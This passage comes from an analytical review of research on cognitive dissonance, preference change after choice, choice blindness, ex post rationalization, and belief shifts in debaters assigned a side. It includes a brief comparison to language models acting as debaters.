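There are two ways to defend the theory against this. First, students who changed their minds may have relieved their discomfort by doing so, and then remembered the writing as less unpleasant than it was. Second, the analysis used attitudes after the essay, not the change in attitudes. A student who hates the idea of higher fees will probably find the essay more upsetting and also finish with a lower score, whether or not discomfort changes attitudes. The study was not designed to test the role of feelings, and Vaidis and colleagues are careful about what they conclude from this part. The data don't support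 discomfort as the cause, but they can't rule it out.

### Which explanations survive

The replication counts most against the versions of dissonance theory that depend on choice, including Cooper and Fazio's, in which people must feel responsible for a bad result. Supporters of these versions expected a clear difference between the two groups of essay writers, but this very large experiment did not find one.

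Vaidis and colleagues suggest that Festinger's original idea may fit the results better, since it is about inconsistency and both groups of essay writers contradicted themselves. Sleegers makes the same point in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, a news article from the Association for Psychological Science, saying that the gap between the fees essay and the neutral one "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory. In 1978, Greenwald and Ronis also thought it possible that inconsistency alone had roughly this kind of small effect. But an order lowers Festinger's fraction just as a large payment does, so students who were ordered to write should have changed their views less than those given a choice. Anyone defending the original theory has to explain why the order didn't reduce the change.

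Self-perception theory has the same difficulty, because it also predicts little change from an essay written to order. Vaidis and colleagues instead object that the essay writers felt conflicted, while self-perception involves no conflict. I think that objection is weaker than the one based on choice, because people can dislike writing an essay and still infer an opinion from it.

Biased argument search fits the result best. Both groups of essay writers were told to argue only for the increase, so this account predicts that they would shift about equally, as they did. The evidence for it is indirect, because nobody measured which reasons the students thought of or how they weighed them. However, raters scored how persuasive each student's arguments were, so researchers could use the data to check whether students with more persuasive arguments shifted further.

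The low-choice students, who are the closer parallel to an AI debater, changed their views as much as the students who could refuse. Lehr and colleagues reported an effect of choice in GPT-4o, but this result makes it harder to interpret that effect as a human trait, because the replication did not find it in people.

### The argument over felt freedom

The journal published several commentaries on the replication. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, in which case the experiment had no real low-choice group.

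Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They collected 61 studies that reported how free people had felt, and agreed that their own low-choice group had felt relatively free. But in nine of those studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory.

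Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the replication data using how free each student reported feeling instead of whether the experimenter had offered a choice. Students who argued for higher fees shifted towards that position only if they reported a high degree of freedom. Pauer and colleagues conclude that the feeling of choice matters after all, and that the traditional way of producing it may no longer work, because people now click "accept" on cookie banners all the time and consent forms tell them at length that taking part is voluntary.

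A random draw decided which students got the reminder, so those who got it were similar on average to those who did not. But feeling free was not randomly assigned, and students who felt free may have differed from the others in many ways. Sleegers and colleagues give two examples. Someone who detests higher fees may feel cornered by the essay and also be hard to persuade. Someone who generally feels in control of life may feel free to decline and also free to change their mind. In both cases, feeling free and attitude change go together although neither causes the other. The order of the questions adds a third possibility. Students rated their freedom after stating their opinion, so a student who had just expressed some sympathy for higher fees might well have looked back on the essay as voluntary.

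In the neutral group, students who felt freer ended up less favourable to higher fees. Sleegers and colleagues note that dissonance theory does not obviously explain this.

The random assignment itself gives a rough estimate of what felt freedom does. The reminder raised it by 2.06 points, so if each point adds the same amount to a student's attitude, that amount is

$$\frac{2.60 - 2.66}{6.50 - 4.44} \approx -0.03$$

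The confidence interval allows for at most about 0.04 points of attitude per point of freedom, or 0.3 points between a student who feels no freedom and one who feels completely free. The smaller set of before-and-after data is less precise and allows for about 0.1 points of attitude per point of freedom. Any steady effect of the kind Pauer and colleagues have in mind is therefore probably small.

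Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones could answer that people experience full dissonance as soon as they feel a certain minimum of freedom, rather than more dissonance the freer they feel. Dissonance researchers have never agreed on this. But the low-choice students' answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.78, so many of them must have felt hardly free at all. Unless the minimum is very low, those students should have lowered their group's average. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that settling the matter would take experiments with more than two levels of choice.

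### Masks, nerves and filler tasks

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones had other objections. The laboratories ran the study during the pandemic, so students may have blamed their unease on masks and distancing, much as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed a pill. One training video showed a slightly nervous experimenter. They also thought the essays were too long, and that doing an unrelated task first may have made the fees question feel less important to students.

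Sleegers and colleagues answer that if the pandemic had absorbed the students' discomfort, it should have wiped out the effect of the essay as well. This argument holds only if the essay's effect comes entirely from dissonance. If students were also persuaded by their own arguments, masks could have removed the part of the effect due to dissonance and left the rest.

The replicators' reply about the unrelated task is better. They argue that people are nearly always in the middle of something, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby, so if a few minutes of another activity can make the choice effect disappear, it can hardly occur often in ordinary life. They also doubt that anyone would have complained about masks or essay length if the replication had succeeded.

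Another commentary, by Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann, gives a more general reason to be sceptical of such explanations. When large replications fail, the results usually vary little between laboratories, and researchers with impressive publication records are no better than others at reproducing an effect.

Sleegers and colleagues think the effect of choice is weak at best, and that if it depends on so many details, dissonance theory should specify them in advance. They do not claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested one of several procedures.

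### How much the older experiments can prove

The defenders rely mainly on the number of earlier experiments that found an effect of choice. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 of these, all using essays, and found a median of 13.5 people per condition and a maximum of 70. None of the researchers had registered their plans beforehand, and only two of the studies had public data.

The conversion used above for Festinger and Carlsmith shows what such small groups do to a literature. With 13.5 people in each of two groups, a difference counts as statistically significant only if t is at least about 2.06, which means

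$$d = 2.06 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{13.5}} \approx 0.79$$

A smaller observed effect would look like a failure. If the true effect were 0.43, the typical size in social psychology, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and only by overestimating it. Sleegers and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of such an effect needs 86 people per group, more than any of the earlier studies had. So if researchers mostly published their successes, a meta-analysis could easily find an effect of about 0.81 when the true effect was much smaller. Sleegers and colleagues write that the field "might very well be" full of false positives.

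This is a reason to distrust the published effect sizes, but it doesn't show that every effect is false. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, are fairly conciliatory in their textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*. They think the theory can survive but that the essay procedure may not be a good way to test it. They prefer procedures that don't rely on choice, such as studying people who care about animals but eat meat, where a registered replication has already succeeded.

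### Conscripts, fraternities and a failed prophecy

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, reviews studies from outside the laboratory on military conscription, fraternity hazing, and religious groups whose prophecies failed. Conscripts did not come to justify what they had been made to do, harsher initiations did not produce closer fraternities, and the religious groups tended not to survive. The commentary concludes that the induced-compliance effect is fragile and depends on context.

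These cases have the advantage of real stakes, but they do not test induced compliance well. Conscripts have no choice, so the versions of the theory that require choice never predicted that they would adopt the army's views. Hazing tests a different prediction, that people value what they have suffered for. Neither conscripts nor fraternity members have to compose arguments for the other side. If the students in the replication changed their attitudes because of the arguments they wrote, their small shift is consistent with the lack of one among conscripts.

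The theory's most famous illustration is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small group around Dorothy Martin that expected visitors from space. According to Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*, Festinger and his co-authors argued that when no aliens came, the members reinterpreted events and rejected whatever did not fit their beliefs.

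Kelly (2025), in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, found archival evidence that contradicts the account in *When Prophecy Fails*. The group had been recruiting well before the prophecy failed, and its members quickly gave up their beliefs afterwards. The researchers also interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. If Kelly is right, *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer usable as evidence that people cling to a belief after it fails. Kelly's findings have less bearing on the essay experiments, because Martin's followers had been arguing for something they believed.

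## How people revise their preferences after a choice

Psychologists often cite Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment as the first test of dissonance theory, although nobody in it argued against their own view. Brehm had people rate household goods, such as toasters and radios. He then let them choose between two items they had rated about equally, and had them rate the goods again. Ratings tended to rise for the item they had chosen and fall for the one they had turned down.

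A free-choice experiment measures how people rate options before and after choosing between them. Researchers repeated this experiment for decades with similar results. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, mentions versions with children, monkeys and people who could not remember what they had chosen.

Dissonance theory attributes the result to discomfort. A woman who takes the toaster still knows what was good about the radio and what is wrong with the toaster, and both clash with her choice. She can relieve the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the radio. According to self-perception theory, she notices that she took the toaster and concludes that she must like it more.

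She has done nothing she disagrees with, unlike the student who writes in favour of higher fees. She is more like a debater who picks a side, as some language models do in later experiments, than one who is assigned a side.

### Ratings can move when preferences do not

In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that free-choice experiments can produce Brehm's result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the toaster is truly worth 6.4 to the woman and the radio 5.6. Her first ratings are slightly off, and she gives both a 6. She then picks the toaster, because she does like it better. The second time, she rates both items accurately. Researchers add the rise of the chosen item to the fall of the rejected one and call the total the spread:

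$$\text{spread} = (6.4 - 6) + (6 - 5.6) = 0.8$$

It looks as if choosing the toaster pushed the two items apart, but she preferred it by 0.8 all along.

Averaging over many people does not remove the effect of such errors on spread, because researchers calculate spread from what each person chose. A second woman might value the radio at 6.4 and the toaster at 5.6, but also rate both 6 at first. She picks the radio, and her second ratings move in the opposite direction from the first woman's. The average rating of each item across the two women stays the same, but each woman's spread is +0.8.

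Some researchers compare the choosers with a control group that rates everything twice and never chooses. The comparison is still biased, because researchers usually drop the choosers who pick the item they had rated lower, who make up about a quarter of the total. Those people's second ratings would probably have moved in the opposite direction from the other choosers' ratings. The control group contains similar people, but they stay in because researchers can't identify them without seeing them choose.

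The same mistake affected an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The researchers found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, had the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected sticker against the third. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% in a control group that had not made the first choice. The researchers concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less. But each child may have slightly preferred some stickers to others from the start. In that case, a child who picked A over B ranked the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C in only one of those orders. Children would therefore take the rejected sticker about 33% of the time even if their preferences never changed.

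Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that free-choice experiments will find a positive spread if preferences are stable, ratings contain some error, and both ratings and choices partly reflect preferences. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, but they recovered part of it.

One step of the proof assumes that the average gap between two items stays the same from the first rating to the second. That is reasonable for a pair with equal first ratings, like the toaster and the radio. But if the first ratings were 7 and 5, chance probably contributed to the gap, which will tend to shrink in the second rating. Most people choose the item they had rated higher, so shrinking gaps reduce the spread and can even make it negative. The objection to Brehm's design still holds, but only an experiment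 can show how large the bias is.

### Ranking twice before choosing

Chen and Risen measured the bias by changing the order of the tasks. They had 80 students at the University of Chicago rank fifteen art prints twice by how much they would like to own them. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings. The other half made it after both, so it could not have influenced either ranking.

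The table gives the average spread, in places on the ranking, for this experiment and for a second one with 100 students.

| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the prints that students would later choose had already moved up, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (d ≈ 0.15). When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they found a statistically significant effect of choosing (p = 0.046).

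They wondered whether the students had too little at stake to feel any dissonance. Each student had made twelve choices and would receive only one of the posters. In the second experiment, they promised students the print they chose. The gap between the groups grew to 1.00 place and came close to significance (p = 0.06). Using the same conversion as for the Stanford experiment,

$$d = 1.89 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{50}} \approx 0.38$$

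An experiment with 50 people per group would miss a true effect of this size about half the time, so the second experiment is weak evidence against an effect of choosing. If anything, it suggests a modest effect.

Later studies support this reading. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies (2,191 participants) that each used some method of removing the bias. They found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence of publication bias.

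That is much stronger evidence than Brehm's original design could provide. But the studies averaged only about 51 participants each, and a meta-analysis of small essay experiments had also seemed to support dissonance strongly before the 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice. At least one experiment also found a contrary result. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, participants compared the items directly instead of rating them one by one, and their choices had no detectable effect on their preferences.

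Another way to remove the bias is to make the choice meaningless. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People's preferences shifted towards the destination they thought they had chosen, even though the supposed choice could not have revealed anything about their tastes.

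The change may also last. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people in another experiment on holiday destinations still rated the ones they had chosen higher three years later. This happened only if they had made the choice themselves, not if a computer had told them what to choose.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch a person's answer, and the person then explains the new answer as if it were their own. In the first such experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive and sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Participants often failed to notice the switch and readily explained what they liked about the face they had not chosen.

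Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a two-page survey on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should.

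The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. People corrected 47% of the reversed answers, usually saying that they must have misread the statement, and 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. People were less likely to miss a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed about a third when they had marked the very end of the scale.

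During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same group tested whether this could affect how people intended to vote (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants rated twelve statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a matching strip with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original answers when taking back the form. On average, this changed 6.8 of the twelve answers. The experimenter then asked people to justify about four of the changed answers, and they corrected 22% of those. In the end, 92% accepted a total score that placed them with the opposing coalition.

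Participants' voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale in the direction of the false score, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers were not altered. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition. That figure includes 12% who were undecided before and after the experiment and 6% who began undecided and then formed a preference. About 29% moved from supporting one coalition to being undecided or supporting the other.

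It is unclear how general this effect is. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina that found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident in switched answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the switch. In the United States, false feedback did make voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

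In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) looked at how long the shift lasts. They ran the same procedure with 140 people and then with another 232. Participants marked their agreement with twelve political statements on a tablet. The software moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give reasons. People accepted about half of the moved answers as their own. They rated the same statements again on paper, first in the same session and then about a week later.

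Combining the estimates from both experiments gives these average shifts towards the false answer, in millimetres on a 100 mm scale:

| | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer, only confirmed it | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted the false answer, gave reasons for it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected the false answer, only confirmed answers | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected the false answer, gave reasons for answers | 3.9 | 1.7 |

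These figures have a weakness similar to the one Chen and Risen identified, because people chose which answers to correct and had been less sure of the ones they let stand. A safer comparison is between all the statements that the software moved and those it left alone, since it picked them at random. On this comparison, the shift was 12 or 13 mm in the same session and about 5 to 7 mm a week later. These shifts are smaller than those for accepted answers because they include the answers that people corrected, but they show that part of the change lasted a week.

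The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain. It was not statistically significant in either experiment across all the moved answers. It appeared only among the answers people accepted, and people who had to give reasons accepted fewer of them, so the two groups may not be comparable. This is less of a worry because people who had been less sure of an answer did not shift noticeably further.

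The second experiment also timed the explanations, which took between 36 seconds and just over four minutes. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who talked for longer did not shift further. A longer explanation might be expected to go with a larger shift if biased argument search caused the extra shift, but talking time is a poor measure of the reasons someone thinks of.

Self-perception theory explains the basic result well. People see an answer they believe they gave and take it as evidence of what they think. Dissonance theory explains it less well, because someone who doesn't notice the switch has no obvious conflict to resolve. However, the lower confidence in Argentina suggests that some people sensed a mismatch but couldn't say what it was.

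The shift depended heavily on people mistaking the false answer for their own, and those who corrected it barely shifted. A debater who knows that somebody else picked their side does not make that mistake, so the large shifts in these experiments are a poor guide to what assigned debaters will do.

### A formula for justifying a past choice

In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) model mathematically how people justify what they have already done. One of their examples is a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army who said in 1978 that years of violence had achieved virtually nothing, but that stopping would mean admitting people had died for nothing.

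The theory concerns someone who decides twice. The person takes a first action, a₁, from a menu A₁, learns the state of the world, s, and then takes a second action, a₂, from a menu A₂, which may depend on the first action and on s. The function u gives the material utility of the outcome, meaning what the person really gets from it. The person can also adopt a rationale, v, which is another set of preferences that they could plausibly hold. At the second step, they pick a₂ and v together to make this as large as possible:

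$$(1-\gamma)\,u(a_1,a_2,s) + \gamma\,\bigl[v(a_1,a_2,s) - v^{*}(s)\bigr]$$

The term v*(s) is the highest value of v the person could have reached in state s through any actions open to them at either step. The part in square brackets compares what the person has done with the best they could have done, judged by the preferences they have adopted. It is zero if the whole course of action looks ideal under those preferences, and negative otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on having been right. A person with γ = 0 cares only about the real outcome.

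Suppose Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Seeing the game would really give him 180 units of utility, driving through the snow would lose him 200, and buying the ticket lost him 100. He can persuade himself that seeing the game is worth anything from 0 to 400 units.

- If he stays at home, his material utility is −100. No rationale can make buying an unused ticket look right, because not buying it would always have saved him 100. The bracket is therefore −100 at best, and his total is −100.
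- If he goes, his material utility is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth 300, then going gives him 300 − 200 − 100 = 0, exactly as much as never buying the ticket. The bracket is zero, and his total is −120(1 − γ).

He goes if 120(1 − γ) is less than 100, that is, if γ is greater than 1/6. He then drives through the snow believing that he loves basketball more than he really does. If the ticket had been free, staying home would not have made accepting it a mistake, so he would have had nothing to justify and would have stayed home.

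The theory has to limit which preferences people can adopt. If they could adopt preferences that rank every outcome equally, any choice would look ideal and the theory would predict nothing unusual. Eyster and colleagues suggest allowing only preferences that some people act on when they know all the facts. Some fans would pay $100 and drive through snow to see a game, but hardly anyone would pay $100 to eat a ticket. If Bob had bought a financial option and could use it only at a further loss of $20, he would let it expire, because he can't persuade himself that he likes having less money.

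The theory also requires that Bob had a choice. If the ticket was a gift and he lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, the theory predicts that he stays at home. Eyster and colleagues cite a study of company takeovers that fits this prediction. Firms were less willing to sell a business if its price had unexpectedly risen after they agreed to buy it, but the effect was much weaker once the chief executive responsible had left. The tuition essays fit the theory less well, because students who were ordered to write them changed their views as much as students who could refuse.

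The theory also applies to beliefs. People can change how likely they think something was to begin with, instead of changing what they want. The theory predicts that people who state an opinion before seeing the evidence will afterwards stay too close to that opinion, compared with people who state one only after seeing the evidence.

However, it does not explain Brehm's result very well. If the woman prefers the toaster, taking it was no mistake and her real preferences already make the bracket zero, so the theory gives her no reason to change her ratings. Dissonance theory does, because the radio still has good points that she gave up. Eyster and colleagues know about the bias in Brehm's design and cite a 2013 experiment by Arad that removed it and still found that people came to like what they had chosen. Their theory applies to that finding only if people had second thoughts about their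 choice.

### When a choice is worth learning from

In the basketball example, rationalising leaves Bob 20 units worse off than staying at home. Cushman argues that people nevertheless benefit from rationalising on average. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning, but these influences often contain useful information. A crawling infant pulls back from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then adopts the belief that would have made pulling back sensible, that heights are dangerous, it gains a true belief that will be useful later.

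Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" because the belief did not cause the action. He differs here from Bem, whose self-perception theory describes people trying to work out the real causes of their actions.

Cushman accepts that rationalising would be harmful if people acted only on good reasons or by mistake. Someone who wants a cookie, knows that the cookies are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake should not conclude that they never wanted one. His argument depends on how often people's unreasoned actions are good ones. It also depends on people rationalising as much as psychologists have claimed, which Stafford disputes in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Cushman's evidence includes results from Brehm's method and the monkey experiment, and Chen and Risen's objection applies to both.

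Cushman compares rationalisation to Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of an explanation in the light of new evidence. If θ is a possible set of beliefs and desires and a is the action, then

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(a)}$$

Suppose the woman has no idea whether she prefers the toaster or the radio, so the probability is 0.5 for each. Suppose also that when she follows her gut feeling, she chooses the one she prefers 80% of the time. If she then reaches for the toaster, the probability that she prefers it rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, so she has good reason to rate it higher than before. Chen and Risen showed that an observer can learn about her preferences from her choice, and she can learn about them in the same way if she is unsure of them.

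If a coin decides which item she gets, the probability of getting the toaster is 0.5 whatever she prefers, so under the formula she learns nothing about her own taste from the result. The people who thought they had chosen between Thailand and Greece also had nothing to learn about their tastes from the result, but they changed their ratings anyway.

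## Debaters and lawyers who are assigned a side

The debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied knew that their side had been assigned at random, so they couldn't treat the assignment as a clue to their own views or to which side was right. Laboratory experiments often lack this safeguard, so people asked to defend a claim may suspect that the researcher believes it and move towards it for that reason alone.

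The experiment took place at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries, and the tournaments used 19 motions. For each motion, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and were not allowed to research the topic. They then debated for about an hour, with two teams of two on each side. They filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after the debate but before they heard the result.

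Many debaters must have drawn a side they already agreed with, so the experiment measures the effect of being assigned a side, whether or not the debater agreed with it.

### Facts, confidence and donations

The motion regretting the EU's introduction of free movement shows what the surveys measured. The proposition team argues for a motion, and the opposition team argues against it.

- Factual beliefs. Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true, such as the one about British doubts over the Schengen Area. That statement helps the proposition if it is true. When a statement helped the opposition, the researchers subtracted the answer from 100, so a higher number always means a belief that suits the proposition.
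- Confidence. Debaters estimated how likely it was that a proposition team would come first in at least half of the other debates on the same motion. They left out their own debate, which keeps their opinion of their own skill out of the answer.
- Donations. Debaters chose one of nine ways to divide money between the neutral charity and the free-movement one, which suits the opposition.

At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later be assigned to proposition or opposition had nearly identical factual beliefs. The table shows the gap between the two groups after they were assigned sides. A positive number means that each side leaned towards its own case.

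| | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (0–100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps, out of nine options) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation created clear gaps between the two sides in both kinds of belief (95% confidence intervals of roughly 5 to 9 points for facts and 4 to 8 for confidence). The standardised gap in factual beliefs is 0.26, the same as for the tuition essays. But the tuition figure compares people who argued for higher fees with people who argued for neither side, whereas the debaters' figure compares two groups preparing to argue opposite sides. If each side moved equally far, each moved by only about 0.13.

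The size of the gap also depended heavily on the motion. On free movement, the standardised gap was 0.45 for factual beliefs and 0.09 for confidence. On hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, it was 0.83 for factual beliefs and slightly negative for confidence. An experiment that used only one motion and one question could easily have found a large effect or none.

The donation results are less convincing. In an early version of the paper by Schwardmann and colleagues, based on the first two tournaments, debaters became more willing to give to causes that suited their side. The later tournaments showed no such shift before the debate, and in the full sample the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect the online survey is the reason, because the donation question came last, was the most complicated and was answered with less supervision. After the debate the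 gap was statistically significant, but it was only a fifth of one step.

The shifts in belief are hard to explain with dissonance theory or self-perception theory, since both predict little change in people who are told which side to take. A dissonance theorist could reply that the debaters had chosen to enter the tournament and could sit out any motion that made them particularly uncomfortable.

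### An hour of hearing the other side

The two sides' beliefs hardly converged after the debate, even though both had heard the same arguments. The gap in factual beliefs fell by about two points, which could be chance. The researchers asked about confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap in confidence grew by about one point from 6.9, which could also be chance. The growth looks like two points if the starting gap includes the other tournaments. With this many debaters, the researchers had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so they may have missed a smaller fall.

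The debaters took in some of the other side's arguments. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, and the share of arguments that favoured their own side fell from 57.0% to 54.5%. Political differences in their factual beliefs also shrank. Before the debate, debaters whose politics matched the proposition's gave factual answers 4.6 points more favourable to it than debaters whose politics did not. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing the debaters' assigned positions but not their political ones, because many were arguing against their own politics.

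At the online tournaments, the researchers asked the factual questions again on the second day. The gap was still 4.1 points, about 80% of its size straight after the debates. Debaters had answered these same questions before they knew any of the motions, so anyone trying to be consistent with their earlier answers would have made the gap smaller. This is good evidence that debaters weren't just giving answers to suit their side in the debate, although it covers only a day.

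### A tenfold prize for a few cents of accuracy

In the abstract of their published article, Schwardmann and colleagues describe the effect as robust to "a tenfold increase in incentives for accuracy". At the online tournaments, a random draw decided which questions about facts and confidence carried a prize of 5 euros and which carried 50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one.

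How strong a test this is depends on what a debater loses by being biased. Write q for the probability the debater reports, and R for the truth, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The chance of winning the prize is then

$$1-(R-q)^2$$

Suppose the debater would have believed the statement with probability p if they had not been given a side, and that p is a fair estimate. Averaging over the two possible truths gives

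$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the amount by which bias lowers a debater's chance of winning. It is the square of the error, so small errors make little difference. If p is 0.63, a debater who reports 63% wins with probability 0.767, and one who drifts to 70% wins with probability 0.762. The difference is 0.07², or 0.0049, which lowers expected winnings by about 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros and 2.5 cents when it is 5 euros.

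Even this overstates the loss. The 7 points are the full gap between the two sides, so if each side moved by half of that, the loss on a 50-euro question is about 6 cents. The researchers also paid out only one question of each kind. The instructions mention 35 paid questions, and if about half carried the large prize, a 7-point error on one of them cost a debater between one and two cents on average.

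The same average shift in belief loses more money when a few debaters account for most of it, because an error twice as big costs four times as much. If one debater in five moved by 35 points and the others did not move at all, the average shift would still be 7 points, but the average cost on a 50-euro question would be about €1.20. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate the cost differently, by comparing debaters with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side. Adjudicators won the prize with probability 0.693, while debaters won with probability 0.656 for the small prize and 0.653 for the large one, a difference of about €0.19 and €2 in expected winnings. But adjudicators are experienced debaters who were not about to give a speech, and they may have known more or had more time to think, which probably explains part of the €2.

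Ten times such a small cost is still small, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether debaters could have corrected themselves if the stakes had been high. The result was also not very precise, since the 95% confidence interval includes the large prize closing about 70% of the gap in factual beliefs and nearly doubling it. The gap in confidence did fall, from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this could be chance (p ≈ 0.11).

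The test still has some value. The instructions told debaters that they didn't need to understand the formula, only that they would do best by reporting what they really believed. A debater who believed this and saw "50 euro" next to a question may have tried harder than the formula warranted. The safest reading is that a modest incentive for accuracy did not remove the bias. An incentive large enough to change how debaters prepared might remove it.

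### Experience and awareness

Experienced debaters were less biased about facts. The factual gap was 10.0 points among debaters with less than the median experience and 4.1 among the rest. The numbers are similar for debaters who had often got past the preliminary rounds of big tournaments. However, experienced debaters' confidence was as biased towards their own side as anyone's. They may just have known more of the facts, which leaves less room for a convenient guess, whereas nobody can look up how a motion will go in the other rooms. People also choose how long to keep debating, so the difference may not be due to practice.

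The adjudicators, who were neutral, had factual beliefs averaging 54.6 at the online tournaments, compared with 51.5 for the opposition and 60.5 for the proposition. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that the two sides moved equally far. On these figures the proposition moved somewhat further, about 6 points to the opposition's 3, but the adjudicators are different people, so their average is only a rough guide to what the debaters would have reported without an assigned side.

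Adjudicators also knew about the bias. When asked to predict each side's answers, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs (the actual gap was 7.8) and 7.7 points in confidence (the actual gap was 7.2). Most adjudicators have been debaters themselves, so the debating community seems to be well aware of the bias even though its members still show it.

### One-sided preparation

Biased argument search explains the shift by what debaters do in their 15 minutes. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more that they considered very strong. Schwardmann and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the shift passed through this imbalance. The answer was 44% for confidence but only 14% for factual beliefs, and the latter figure was too imprecise to rule out zero. (For donations it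 was 58%, but of an effect that may not exist.)

It is unsurprising that confidence depends on the arguments, since someone who can think of four points for the proposition and two against it has a direct reason to expect the proposition to win. It is less clear why having more arguments should change a guess about a survey of British opinion, and mostly it did not. Within each side, the lopsidedness of debaters' arguments was barely correlated with their factual beliefs (0.06). Schwardmann and colleagues present this as support for an assumption behind their analysis. It also counts against the idea that the arguments changed the beliefs, because the two should then be more strongly correlated.

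A count of arguments is a crude measure, because a debater might find two arguments for each side and dwell on only one side's pair. Still, the number of arguments people found leaves about six of the seven points in factual beliefs unexplained.

People may also come to believe their own side because belief makes them more convincing. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that self-deception helps people deceive others, since someone who believes what they are saying gives fewer signs of lying. The tournaments offer slight support. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose factual beliefs already happened to fit the side they later drew, and to debaters who were more confident in their side just before speaking. These results are only marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10), and the first could also arise because debaters who already know a few convenient facts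 have more to say.

### A motorcycle accident

Economists and psychologists had studied assigned sides long before this in bargaining experiments. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate in pairs, knowing that a strike would cost both sides money if they failed to agree. In the first experiment, negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were biased towards their own role.

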